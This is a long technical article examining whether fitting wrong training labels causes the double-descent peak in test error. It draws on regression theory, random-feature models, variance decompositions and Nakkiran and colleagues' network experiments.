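# Whether fitting label noise causes double descent in test error

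## Test error against model size, and what label noise is

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its whole training set, and then falls again, often to a lower level than before. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and showed it in neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. The pattern was surprising because the standard account in statistics explained the rise but not the second fall.

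Mathematicians can derive the peak exactly for some simple models, but not yet for deep networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, conclude that a complete theory "remains elusive", and Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, still treat the cause as an open question. One possible cause is mistakes in the training labels. If some training images are labeled with the wrong class, a network that fits every label has to fit the mistakes too, and doing so may cause the peak.

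### Training a network and measuring its errors

Most of the relevant experiments concern classification. A training set consists of n examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a label that names one of K classes. CIFAR-10, the most common dataset in these experiments, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its parameters, to compute a probability for each class from an image. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss on the labels as given. The loss penalises poor predictions and is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the label. An algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps, and one pass through the training set is an epoch.

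Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training.

Experimenters usually change a network's size through its width, the number of units or channels in each layer. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) varies the width of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, by giving its successive blocks k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, so k alone sets the network's size. The ordinary ResNet-18 has k = 64. An error-capacity curve plots test error against size, with the training procedure held fixed. The curve shows double descent if it falls, rises to a peak and falls again, and single descent if it falls throughout the range of sizes tested.

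A network interpolates when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so that its training error is about zero. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a given training procedure achieves this. A model needs roughly one parameter for each number it has to match, so n training examples require n parameters for a single output and n × K for K classes. Belkin and colleagues found the threshold close to n × K in a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 handwritten digits. With 784 pixels per digit and ten classes, the required 40,000 parameters correspond to about 50 hidden units. By the same count, ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters. The count is only a guide, since the threshold also depends on the training procedure.

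### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

In the older account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows. Very small models miss real structure in the data, very large ones fit accidental patterns in the sample, and the best size lies in between. Belkin and colleagues cite a leading textbook for the view that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will usually do badly on new examples. Meanwhile, practitioners kept training networks to zero error and getting good predictions from them.

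The usual explanation of the U splits test error into bias and variance. Both are defined over many training runs of the same network, each with a fresh sample, fresh label noise and fresh random starting weights. Bias measures how far the networks' average prediction is from the truth, and variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. For squared error, expected test error exactly equals squared bias plus variance plus any noise in the test labels. In the classical account, bias falls and variance grows as the model gets larger, so test error can follow a U.

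Variance does not have to keep growing with model size, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, attributes double descent largely to variance, which can become very large near the threshold and fall again beyond it. Measurements on real networks fit this. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, found that the part of the variance due to optimisation shrinks with width once a network is overparameterised. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that bias fell steadily with width while variance rose and then fell. If the rise in variance is large enough, test error has a peak, but where bias dominates, test error only falls. This single descent was the most common result in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

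Belkin and colleagues showed the U and the second fall in test error on one curve. Their clearest example uses random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Fitting the second layer is ordinary least squares on N features. Once N exceeds the number of training examples n, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, and they chose the one with the smallest coefficients. With 10,000 digits from the MNIST dataset as training data, test error first fell as N grew, rose sharply to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U.

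They attribute the second fall to smoothness. At the threshold, the model has just enough features to pass through every training point, so it must use whatever coefficients do that, however large. With more features, it can fit the points with smaller coefficients, and the fitted function swings less between them. In a toy example with ten data points, the rescaled size of the coefficient vector was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

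The same shape appeared on other image, speech and text datasets and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues also offered reasons why hardly anyone had noticed it. The peak can occupy a narrow range of model sizes, so a coarse sweep can miss it. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, flattens the peak. So does early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving.

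### Two recipes for wrong labels

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. Real datasets contain some because annotators make mistakes. Experimenters usually add more on purpose so that they know which labels are wrong. The noise rate, p below, is the share of labels they corrupt. The two common ways of corrupting labels give different amounts of noise for the same stated percentage.

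Under the wrong-classes recipe, which Nakkiran and colleagues use, a label stays correct with probability 1 − p and otherwise becomes one of the K − 1 wrong classes, each equally likely. Under the all-classes recipe, the experimenter replaces each label with probability q, drawing the new class from all K, including the true one, so some replacements change nothing. This recipe goes back at least to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which used it to show that image networks can fit even completely random labels. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the two recipes "symm-exc" and "symm-inc", because the first excludes the true class and the second includes it.

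When a fraction q of the labels is replaced with classes drawn uniformly from all K, one in K replacements on average matches the true class, so the real noise rate is p = q(K − 1)/K. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same formula. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 15% makes 13.5% of the labels wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that their 20% setting changes 18% of the labels and their 100% setting changes 90%.

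A gap of 1.5 percentage points is unlikely to remove a peak in test error, but it makes peak heights from different papers slightly harder to compare. It is sometimes unclear which recipe a paper used. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) describe their corrupted labels as "assigned uniformly at random", which suggests the all-classes recipe, but they also say their double-descent experiment follows the settings of Nakkiran and colleagues exactly, so their 15% label noise could refer to either recipe.

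Both recipes produce symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely. People labeling data, however, confuse some pairs of classes far more often than others. The survey describes symmetric noise as unrealistic, though it remains the main baseline for experiments.

### Scoring against clean or noisy test labels

Papers also differ in whether they measure test error against the true labels or against labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels. Using corrupted labels gives higher error. Nakkiran and colleagues use both kinds of label in different plots, and remark that the two curves are linear rescalings of each other.

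Let e be the error on clean test labels, and corrupt the test labels by the wrong-classes recipe at rate p.

- With probability 1 − p the test label is still correct, and the network errs with probability e.
- With probability p the test label is wrong. If the network predicts the true class, it now counts as mistaken. If it predicts a wrong class, which happens with probability e, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of agreeing with the corrupted label by luck. It therefore counts as mistaken with probability 1 − e/(K − 1).

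Adding the two cases gives

noisy error = (1 − p)e + p(1 − e/(K − 1)) = p + e(1 − pK/(K − 1)).

With p = 0.15, K = 10 and e = 0.10, the noisy error is 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.833, or about 0.233. The same network can therefore have an error of 10% in one plot and 23% in another. For the all-classes recipe, the formula becomes q(K − 1)/K + (1 − q)e, which gives 0.22 for a stated noise rate of 15%.

As long as p is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of e is positive, so scoring against noisy labels cannot create or remove a peak, or change the model width at which it occurs. It does make the peak shorter. At 15% noise, a peak of six percentage points on clean labels measures five on noisy labels, and the reduction grows with the noise rate. Testing whether more noise makes a taller peak therefore requires comparing heights on clean labels.

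The rescaling holds for the error rate but not for every performance measure. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) derive the general version in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires a loss whose sum over all K possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. Counting errors meets that condition, since exactly K − 1 of the K labels disagree with any prediction. Cross-entropy doesn't, because it penalizes a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. Test loss can therefore peak where test error does not. Cheng and Spiegel trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, which makes the noisy test error 90% whatever the network predicts. Near the threshold, the average test loss reached 8.66, against 2.30 for a network that gives every class the same probability. A claim about "the peak" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies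 the quantity plotted.

### What moves the threshold

The number of parameters alone does not determine whether a network interpolates. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches close to zero training error. In symbols, for a procedure T, a data distribution D and a small tolerance ε,

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n samples from D is at most ε }.

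The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. They hypothesise that enlarging the model, or anything else that raises effective complexity, lowers test error when effective complexity is well below or well above the actual sample size. It can raise test error only in the critical region, where the two are about equal. They admit that the hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way to choose ε (they use 0.1) and no formula for the width of the critical region.

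The definition explains several shifts that they observed. Training for longer lets the same network fit more samples, which raises its effective complexity, so a narrower network can reach the threshold. Data augmentation has the opposite effect. The network sees randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, all with the same label, and because it must get all the copies right, it can fit fewer originals. Adding training samples doesn't change the network's effective complexity but raises the number of samples that complexity has to match. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of networks that learn modular arithmetic, reports that stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, also pushes the threshold towards larger models.

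Label noise also moves the interpolation threshold, the width at which a network can just fit its training set. A network that has learned what ships look like can fit thousands of correctly labeled ships with little extra capacity, but it has to fit each randomly wrong label separately because those labels follow no pattern. A given network can therefore fit fewer samples when there is more noise, and the threshold moves to greater widths. Changing the noise rate shifts the peak in test error sideways and may also change its height. A comparison at a single width can be badly misleading, because a network at the threshold with 20% noise may be well past it with none. Judging the effect of noise therefore requires comparing whole curves of test error against width.

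### The noise hypothesis and its rival

The noise hypothesis is that the peak in test error comes from fitting wrong labels. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that double descent "might be a result of overfitting of noises", after standard training gave a peak and their noise-robust method gave single descent. Noise-robust training is any method designed to keep a model from fitting wrong labels. Their method, self-adaptive training, gradually replaces the given labels with a running average of the model's own predictions. Their claim can mean two different things.

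On the strong reading, the peak appears only when some labels are wrong. Some results look consistent with this. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that removing the label noise eliminated double descent, though that experiment varied training time and kept network size fixed. On the weak reading, noise enlarges a peak that other causes can also produce. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier work this way, with a higher peak at higher noise rates. OpenAI's own account of the Nakkiran experiments describes the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss".

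Nakkiran and colleagues accept that label noise enlarges the peak but argue that the effect is "not fundamentally about label noise, but rather about model mis-specification", a mismatch between the true relation in the data and what the model can express. They argue that at the threshold, effectively only one setting of the network fits the training data. If the labels are even slightly noisy, or slightly beyond what the model can represent, fitting them makes that one solution predict badly on other data. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and SGD tends to find one that fits the difficult examples and still predicts well. On this view, the peak occurs because the model is barely able to fit hard data, and label noise is just a convenient way to make data hard.

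They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose a fixed, invertible rule corrupts the labels, but the rule is so intricate that its output looks random to any network of this kind. The data then contain no randomness, and an ideal predictor with access to the rule would lose no accuracy. The networks, however, would train exactly as they do on random noise, and the same peak would appear. The argument is persuasive that the peak does not require randomness. It is less persuasive that the peak does not require wrong labels, because a ship labelled "frog" by an intricate rule still has the wrong label, and a defender of the noise hypothesis can still say that fitting such labels causes the peak. Separating the two views requires labels that are right but still hard to fit.

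A single clear peak in test error on correctly labelled data would refute the strong reading. Belkin and colleagues arguably found one in 2018. They don't describe corrupting the labels in MNIST or their other datasets, though annotation errors could still have contributed to the peaks there. Their synthetic example avoids this problem by fitting a known function on a circle. One version has no noise at all, and the error still peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of samples. But this is regression with a very simple model, so it doesn't settle what happens in a deep classifier.

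The weak reading is harder to refute. It would count against this reading if the peak in test error did not grow as the noise rate rose, in an experiment that held everything else fixed, used clean test labels, and tested enough model widths to locate the top of the peak.

Two results together would count against the rival view that the peak comes from data being hard to fit: a network just large enough to fit a difficult but correctly labelled dataset shows no peak, and wrong labels that are no harder to fit do produce one. A steadily falling test error curve under a noise-robust method is weaker evidence than it looks. Such a method keeps the network from fitting the wrong labels, which are also the hardest part of the training set to fit, so both views predict a smaller peak.

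## What solvable regression models say about the source of the peak

In linear regression, labels are real numbers rather than classes, and label noise is a random error added to each number. A mathematician can set this noise to exactly zero and still compute the whole curve of test error against model size. Image datasets don't allow this, since a few annotation mistakes always remain. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces peaks in such regression models back to about three decades before the recent work on neural networks.

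The strong version of the noise hypothesis, that test error peaks only when there is label noise, holds in some of these models but not others, depending on whether the model can already express the true relation at the interpolation threshold.

### Why the fit becomes unstable at the threshold

The matrix X has one row for each of n samples and one column for each of p features, and the vector y holds the n labels. Least squares chooses coefficients b that minimize the squared length of y − Xb. When p is below n, there is normally one best b. When p is above n, minimum-norm least squares takes the shortest b that fits every label exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that gradient descent started at zero ends at this solution. This makes minimum-norm least squares a reasonable stand-in for a network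 trained by gradient descent without an explicit penalty.

The peak in test error at p = n comes from the singular values of X, which measure how strongly X stretches each direction in coefficient space. If a unit change in b along some direction changes the fitted labels by σ, then fitting a label component of size c takes a coefficient of size c/σ. With σ = 0.1, a random error of 1 in the labels becomes an error of 10 in the coefficients, or a squared error of 100.

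With n samples and p random features of variance 1, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix is roughly the gap between √n and √p. For 100 samples, it is about 5 with 25 features, about 1 with 81, and close to zero with 100. It then rises to about 1 with 121 features and 10 with 400. As p approaches n, the last few features are nearly linear combinations of the others, and the fit needs huge coefficients to separate their effects.

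The smallest case has one sample and one feature x, with true coefficient β and label error ε. The fitted coefficient is y/x = β + ε/x. Because x is sometimes very close to zero, the average of (ε/x)² is infinite. The average squared error that the noise causes in the coefficients drops to the noise variance with either one sample and three features or three samples and one feature.

### A model with missing features

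Small singular values amplify any part of the labels that the features can't account for, such as label noise. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyzes a model with another such part.

The true label depends on D independent Gaussian features. The signal has squared norm 1, spread evenly over the D coefficients, and the label noise has variance s. The fit uses only p of the D features. Varying p with n and D fixed changes the model's size but not the data, as in a plot of test error against network width.

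Split each label into the part that comes from the p features in use and everything else. The second part consists of the signal in the other D − p features plus the label noise. Its variance is

v = 1 − p/D + s.

Because the features are independent, those in use carry no information about this remainder. The missing signal therefore affects minimum-norm least squares exactly as label noise does, and only the sum v matters.

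Below the threshold, the errors in the fitted coefficients come entirely from the remainder. Their expected squared size is v times the expected sum of 1/σ² over the p directions, which for Gaussian features equals p/(n − p − 1). A new test label also has its own unpredictable remainder, with variance v. Adding the two gives, for p ≤ n − 2,

error = (1 − p/D + s)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

Above the threshold, there is an additional loss. The n samples pin down only n of the p directions, and the shortest solution puts zero in the rest, so it loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal in the features it uses. That signal is p/D. The remainder now does damage in n directions rather than p. For p ≥ n + 2,

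error = (p/D)(1 − n/p) + (1 − p/D + s)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

For p between n − 1 and n + 1, the expected error is infinite. With n = 100 and D = 1,000, the formulas give these values:

| Features used (p) | Signal left out | Error with s = 0 | Error with s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.980 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 95 | 0.905 | 22.4 | 28.6 |
| 105 | 0.895 | 23.3 | 29.8 |
| 200 | 0.800 | 1.71 | 2.21 |
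| 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

The column for s = 0 has a very large peak even though every label in it is correct. The last column scores predictions against noisy test labels, so a fair comparison subtracts 0.25 from each entry. Label noise makes the peak taller, raising the error at p = 95 from 22.4 to 28.3, about a quarter more. In this model the strong reading is false, but the weak reading, that noise enlarges a peak that other causes also produce, is true.

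There are two possible objections to using this as a counterexample. Belkin and colleagues state their theorem only for positive noise variance. But the noise enters the proof only through the sum v, so the formula also holds at s = 0 as long as the model leaves out some signal. They also analyse a second model, built on Fourier series, that has no noise at all. There the error tends to

1 − (n/D)(2 − p(1 − n/D)/(p − n))

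for p above n. With n a quarter of D, as in their simulation with D = 1,024, this is about 6.7 at p = 264, 1.8 at p = 300 and 0.75 at p = 1,024.

The other objection is that the curve in the table has no first descent, so strictly speaking it shows a peak without double descent. The error rises from the start because every feature is equally weak, so each new one removes only a thousandth of the missing signal and adds more error than that through variance. With s = 0, the fit needs more than 550 features before it beats a model that always predicts zero.

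A first descent appears if the most useful features come first. Belkin and colleagues plot such a case, with D = 100 features, n = 40 samples and squared coefficients that shrink as 1/j². Their plot includes a little noise, but the general version of their formula also gives the curve without noise (s = 0). On that curve, the error falls from 1 with no features to about 0.05 with 22, rises to 0.38 with 38, is infinite from 39 to 41, and falls to 0.19 at 45. So the full double descent shape can occur without label noise. The error then rises slowly to 0.60 with all 100 features, and the best model is well below the threshold.

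### When the model contains every feature

Suppose the fit uses all D features, so that p = D, and the number of samples varies instead. No features are missing, so the part of the labels that the features don't explain is label noise alone.

With D = 1,000 and no label noise (s = 0), the test error falls from 0.9 at 100 samples to 0.5 at 500 and 0.01 at 990, and is zero from 1,000 on, so there is no peak. With s = 0.25, the error rises from about 1.0 at 500 samples to 27.8 at 990, then falls to 0.5 at 2,000. The strong reading therefore holds in this correctly specified model, where the whole peak comes from label noise.

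The singular values of X are just as small at n = p with or without label noise. Without noise, they don't increase test error, because the labels' component along a direction with a small singular value σ is proportional to σ, and dividing by σ returns the true coefficient. A peak requires both small singular values and a component of the labels that did not come from the features in use.

Hastie and colleagues prove the same thing for a wide class of feature distributions, in the limit where n and p grow together with p/n = γ. With signal strength r² and noise variance σ², the error against clean labels tends to

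- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Both terms that diverge at the threshold γ = 1 are proportional to σ². With σ² = 0, the test error is zero up to the threshold and then rises, because the minimum-norm solution recovers less of the signal as p grows. When Hastie and colleagues leave some of the relevant features out of the fit, the bias can also fall beyond the threshold, which makes double descent more pronounced.

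Missing signal therefore acts as label noise when the features in use cannot predict it and some of it is still missing at the threshold. In the missing-features model, the second condition means D > n. The amount still missing at the threshold is 1 − n/D, so label noise makes up a share s/(s + 1 − n/D) of the combined noise and missing signal that the small singular values amplify. With s = 0.25 and n = 100, that share is 22% if the true function uses 1,000 features and 73% if it uses 110. Even in a model this simple, there is no general figure for how much of the peak is due to label noise, because it depends on how much the model would still get wrong at the threshold if all the labels were right.

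### Networks with a random first layer

Linear regression is an awkward model of neural networks because, when it uses every input, it has as many parameters as inputs. Making the model larger therefore also changes the learning problem. A network with a random, fixed first layer, as with random Fourier features, avoids this because the number of hidden units N can vary while the data and the number of inputs d stay the same.

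In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the exact test error of this network as N, n and d grow in fixed proportion. They allow for a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the loss. In one example, the true function is linear, the labels have no noise, and there are three samples per input dimension. The error still peaks where N = n and diverges there as the penalty goes to zero. Simulations agree closely with the theory. Mei and Montanari consider the noiseless peak particularly important because "many machine learning tasks are usually considered nearly noiseless".

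Test error can peak even when the target is a noiseless linear function. In the large-size limit, each hidden unit behaves like a linear function of the inputs plus an independent random term, which comes from the nonlinearity. The network has to build the target from these noisy units, so at N = n it can't reproduce the target exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a similar example, a linear model in which each feature is the target plus random noise.

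If the true relation also has a nonlinear part, the formula of Mei and Montanari depends on the ratio

ρ = (strength of the linear part) / (strength of the nonlinear part + noise variance).

The nonlinear part is signal that the network can't capture at these sizes, and it is added to the label noise, much like the missing features in v. The researchers warn against equating the nonlinear part with noise, since it is a fixed function that gives the same value whenever the same input recurs. This resembles a thought experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which a complicated but deterministic rule corrupts the labels. Here the deterministic part is a correct label, which makes it stronger evidence against the strong reading.

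#### Two peaks with different causes

The peak in linear regression vanishes without noise, but the peak in random-feature regression doesn't. In *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020), d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli showed that both peaks can occur in the same network. They computed the test loss for all combinations of sample size and network size. When the noise is strong, increasing the number of samples at fixed network size produces one peak at n = d and another at n = N.

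The peak at n = d arises in the same way as the peak in the correctly specified regression. The target is linear in d inputs, so d samples are just enough to determine it, and the peak is entirely due to label noise. The peak at n = N remains even without label noise, because the random choice of first-layer weights also contributes to it. A more nonlinear activation function makes the peak at n = d weaker and the peak at n = N stronger.

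Plots of test error against width can show only the peak at n = N, because widening the network changes N but leaves n and d fixed. The peak at n = d, which label noise fully explains, appears in experiments that vary the amount of data.

d’Ascoli and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks to imitate another network and found both peaks there at high noise. The peak at n = d appeared early in training and the peak at n = N only late, since gradient descent takes longest to fit the directions with the smallest singular values. Their main evidence that the second peak survives without noise, however, comes from the random-feature model.

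#### Dividing the variance among its sources

In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), Adlam and Pennington worked out how much of the peak at N = n comes from label noise and how much from other sources, for the same kind of network. The prediction at a given test point varies with the random initial weights, the random sample of inputs and the label noise. They isolated each source by averaging the predictions over the other two and measuring the variance that remained. To find the joint effect of two sources, they averaged over the third, measured the variance, and subtracted what each of the two explains by itself.

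This gives seven terms. Two are zero in this model, namely the noise alone and the noise combined with the initial weights. Three of the other five stay finite at the threshold. The two that diverge are

- the joint effect of initial weights and sampled inputs
- the joint effect of initial weights, sampled inputs and label noise.

The second term is proportional to the noise variance and disappears when there is no noise, while the first remains. Adlam and Pennington conclude that label noise "exacerbates but does not cause double descent". This conclusion is a theorem for this model and matches the weak reading almost word for word.

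Their analysis also corrects an earlier method of attributing the peak to its sources. Neal and colleagues split the variance into a part due to sampling and a part due to optimisation, and assign any joint effect to whichever part comes second. The diverging term therefore counts as variance due to optimisation if sampling comes first, and as variance due to sampling if the order is reversed. Similarly, Mei and Montanari attribute the noiseless peak to bias because they count only the scatter from label noise as variance, which makes everything else bias by definition. When Adlam and Pennington count all three sources as variance, bias falls steadily with width and stays finite at the threshold.

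Both diverging terms involve the initial weights, so averaging the predictions of k networks with different initial weights divides both terms by k, including the one that contains label noise. The peak shrinks even though every network has fitted every wrong label. A well-tuned ridge penalty can remove the peak. A training method that lowers the peak may therefore be acting on the instability at the threshold rather than on the noise.

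### Contaminated labels in recent work

The noise in these models is usually Gaussian, with the same variance for every label. Wrong labels in practice are more like gross errors in a minority of examples. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated that case with 50 training samples, 20 relevant features and up to 5,000 features in the fit. He corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the training labels by adding 100 to each, and tested on clean data.

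With contaminated labels, the error of minimum-norm least squares rose steadily to a peak at p = n = 50 and fell steadily after it. Werner says this isn't double descent because there is no first descent. With uncontaminated labels and fairly weak Gaussian noise, the error showed the full double descent, with a first minimum at 20 features. Heavy contamination therefore removed the first descent but didn't remove the peak.

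This is unsurprising because adding 100 to a tenth of the labels contributes a mean square of 1,000, while the mean square of the whole signal is only about 20 when the coefficients are standard Gaussian. Including the right features can't make up for the extra variance.

These simulations can't test the strong reading, because the model includes all 20 relevant features long before it reaches the threshold at 50. It is therefore correctly specified there, and any peak has to come from some kind of noise. Werner also stresses that the largest models do well, with errors at 5,000 features comparable to those after training on clean labels. But by the formula for the correctly specified case, a fit with 50 samples and 5,000 independent features recovers only about 1% of the signal. Such a fit withstands contamination largely because it predicts close to zero everywhere.

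In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) study a random-feature model that outputs a probability distribution for each new label, and they let a fixed fraction of the assumed noise distribution be arbitrarily wrong. Their bounds on the predictive variance are the usual variance multiplied by constants that do not depend on width, so a peak in the usual variance appears in the bounds at the same width. These bounds describe the model's predictive uncertainty, and Caprio and colleagues say they are not proposing a predictor with lower test error.

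### Storing wrong labels without using them

In the table for the missing-features model, the fits with 105 and with 1,000 features both match all 100 training labels exactly, including the noise in them. With s = 0.25, that noise adds 6.25 to the error on clean labels in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one, a difference of more than 200-fold. Fitting label noise therefore does not by itself determine how much the noise increases the error.

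*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) turns this observation into a general theory, mostly for classification. Nikolaou distinguishes the information a model stores about the training labels from the information its predictions on new inputs express about the training sample. He proves that every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, equal to n times the uncertainty about a label that remains once the input is known. Expressed information is the entropy of the prediction at a new input over fresh draws of the training sample. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

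His main example has 4,096 training points, two classes and about 15% wrong labels, so every interpolating model stores about 2,400 bits of noise. The effect on new data varies enormously:

| Model | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the unavoidable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
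| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Nikolaou built the first model to make the point. It looks up the training label, right or wrong, for any input it has seen, and uses a majority vote for all others. The wrong labels therefore almost never affect a new prediction. The nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, copies each wrong label to every new input whose closest training example has that label.

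In his account, double descent is a peak in expressed information, which measures how much predictions change from one training sample to another. On this view, fitting wrong labels can't be the whole explanation even where the labels are noisy, since every model beyond the threshold fits them and the error still falls. At the threshold, fitting them also disturbs predictions elsewhere. But high expressed information doesn't show that label noise is the source of the disturbance, because in the missing-features model predictions change a great deal even with perfectly clean labels.

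### From regression to classifiers

The regression results show that test error can peak even when the labels are correct, and they explain how. They don't show how tall the peak would be in a classifier, because squared error has no upper limit, whereas classification error depends only on whether the predicted class is right.

Suppose the missing-features model still has n = 100, D = 1,000 and s = 0, but a prediction counts as wrong only if it has the wrong sign. For Gaussian features, the error rate is then the angle between the true and the fitted coefficients divided by 180 degrees. By a rough calculation, that is about 48.4% with 50 features, 49.3% with 95, 46.7% with 200 and 39.8% with 1,000. The squared error is more than ten times as large with 95 features as with 50, but the error rate is less than one percentage point higher. A large peak in regression can therefore correspond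 to one that is easy to miss in classification.

Peaks also occur in solvable classifiers. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) derives them for two-class linear models that again use only p of d features, and notes that the missing features make the observations "rather noisy". The position of the peak and the best model size both depend on the data distribution. Together with related work, the paper's results show that both also depend on the loss.

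Label noise is also different in kind when labels are classes. If two classes are coded as +1 and −1 and 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the average label for a true +1 is 0.7, and the variance around that average is 0.51. The squared signal is 0.49, so there is slightly more noise than signal, which is heavy noise by the standards of the regression examples. In the missing-features model with D = 1,000, noise would account for just over half of the peak if s were as large as the whole signal.

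Assuming Gaussian features is less of a problem. Hastie and colleagues found the same limiting error for Gaussian features and for the outputs of one type of random nonlinear layer. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) says Gaussian features are rarely useful in practice and uses them for "didactic clarity" before moving to a more general case. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) treats regression on random features as a simplified model of fully trained networks.

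A more serious limitation is that all these models fix their features before training. Hastie and colleagues say that the link to neural networks holds only when training barely changes the weights, and that learning the features could change the results significantly. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same caveat about theorems for this regime. A network that learns its features can adapt them to the data, and may leave much less of the signal unmodelled at its threshold than a random first layer of the same width. In that case the peak on clean labels would be small, and label noise would account for most of the peak seen in experiments. Regression theory can't determine how much signal a trained network leaves out, so this has to be measured in experiments on networks.

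## Standard training with different amounts of label noise

To find out how much of the peak in real networks comes from label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of network at many widths on the same data, with several noise rates, including zero. Test error peaked in every setting with added label noise. It also peaked in most settings without added noise, but not for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the paper's best-known example.

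### Networks and training

Their ResNet-18s range from k = 1 to the ordinary k = 64. They also trained a simpler five-layer convolutional network (CNN), which has four convolutional layers with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, followed by a fully connected layer. At k = 64 it has about 1.56 million parameters and correctly classifies over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images when trained with data augmentation. For translation they used Transformers, the standard architecture for language, with six encoder and six decoder layers, and varied their size by changing the length of the vector that represents each word.

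Nakkiran and colleagues trained their image networks for a very long time. One group used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts each parameter's step size, at a learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 epochs. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, that is about 1.6 million steps. The other group used plain SGD with a shrinking learning rate for 500,000 steps, or 1,280 epochs. The researchers used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation unless they were testing its effect.

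The experiments used training sets with between 0% and 20% of the labels corrupted. The labels were corrupted once, before training, so a mislabelled image kept the same wrong label in every epoch. All the image-network plots except one at 15% noise show error on clean test labels, so the peaks at different noise rates are directly comparable.

### Which settings gave a peak

An appendix to their paper lists the outcome for each combination. A dash means that they list no result.

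| Data | Network and optimiser | Augmentation | Peak at 0% noise | Peak with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | Yes | No | Yes (10%, 20%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | No | No | Yes (10%, 20%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD with weight decay | Yes | – | Yes (10% or 20%; the paper gives both) |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | No | Yes | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | Yes | No | Yes (5%, 10%, 15%, 20%) |
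| CIFAR-10, smaller samples | CNN, SGD | Yes | – | Yes (10%, 20%) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ResNet-18, SGD | No | Yes, in robust error | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Adam | Yes | Yes | Yes (10%, 20%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | No | Yes | – |
| German–English translation | Transformer, Adam | No | Yes | – |
| German–English, smaller samples | Transformer, Adam | No | Yes | – |
| English–French translation | Transformer, Adam | No | Yes | – |

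Leaving adversarial training aside, there are nine settings without added noise. Six gave a peak, and the three that didn't are all on CIFAR-10. (Peaks over training time are a different matter: wherever they looked for one without added noise, they found none.)

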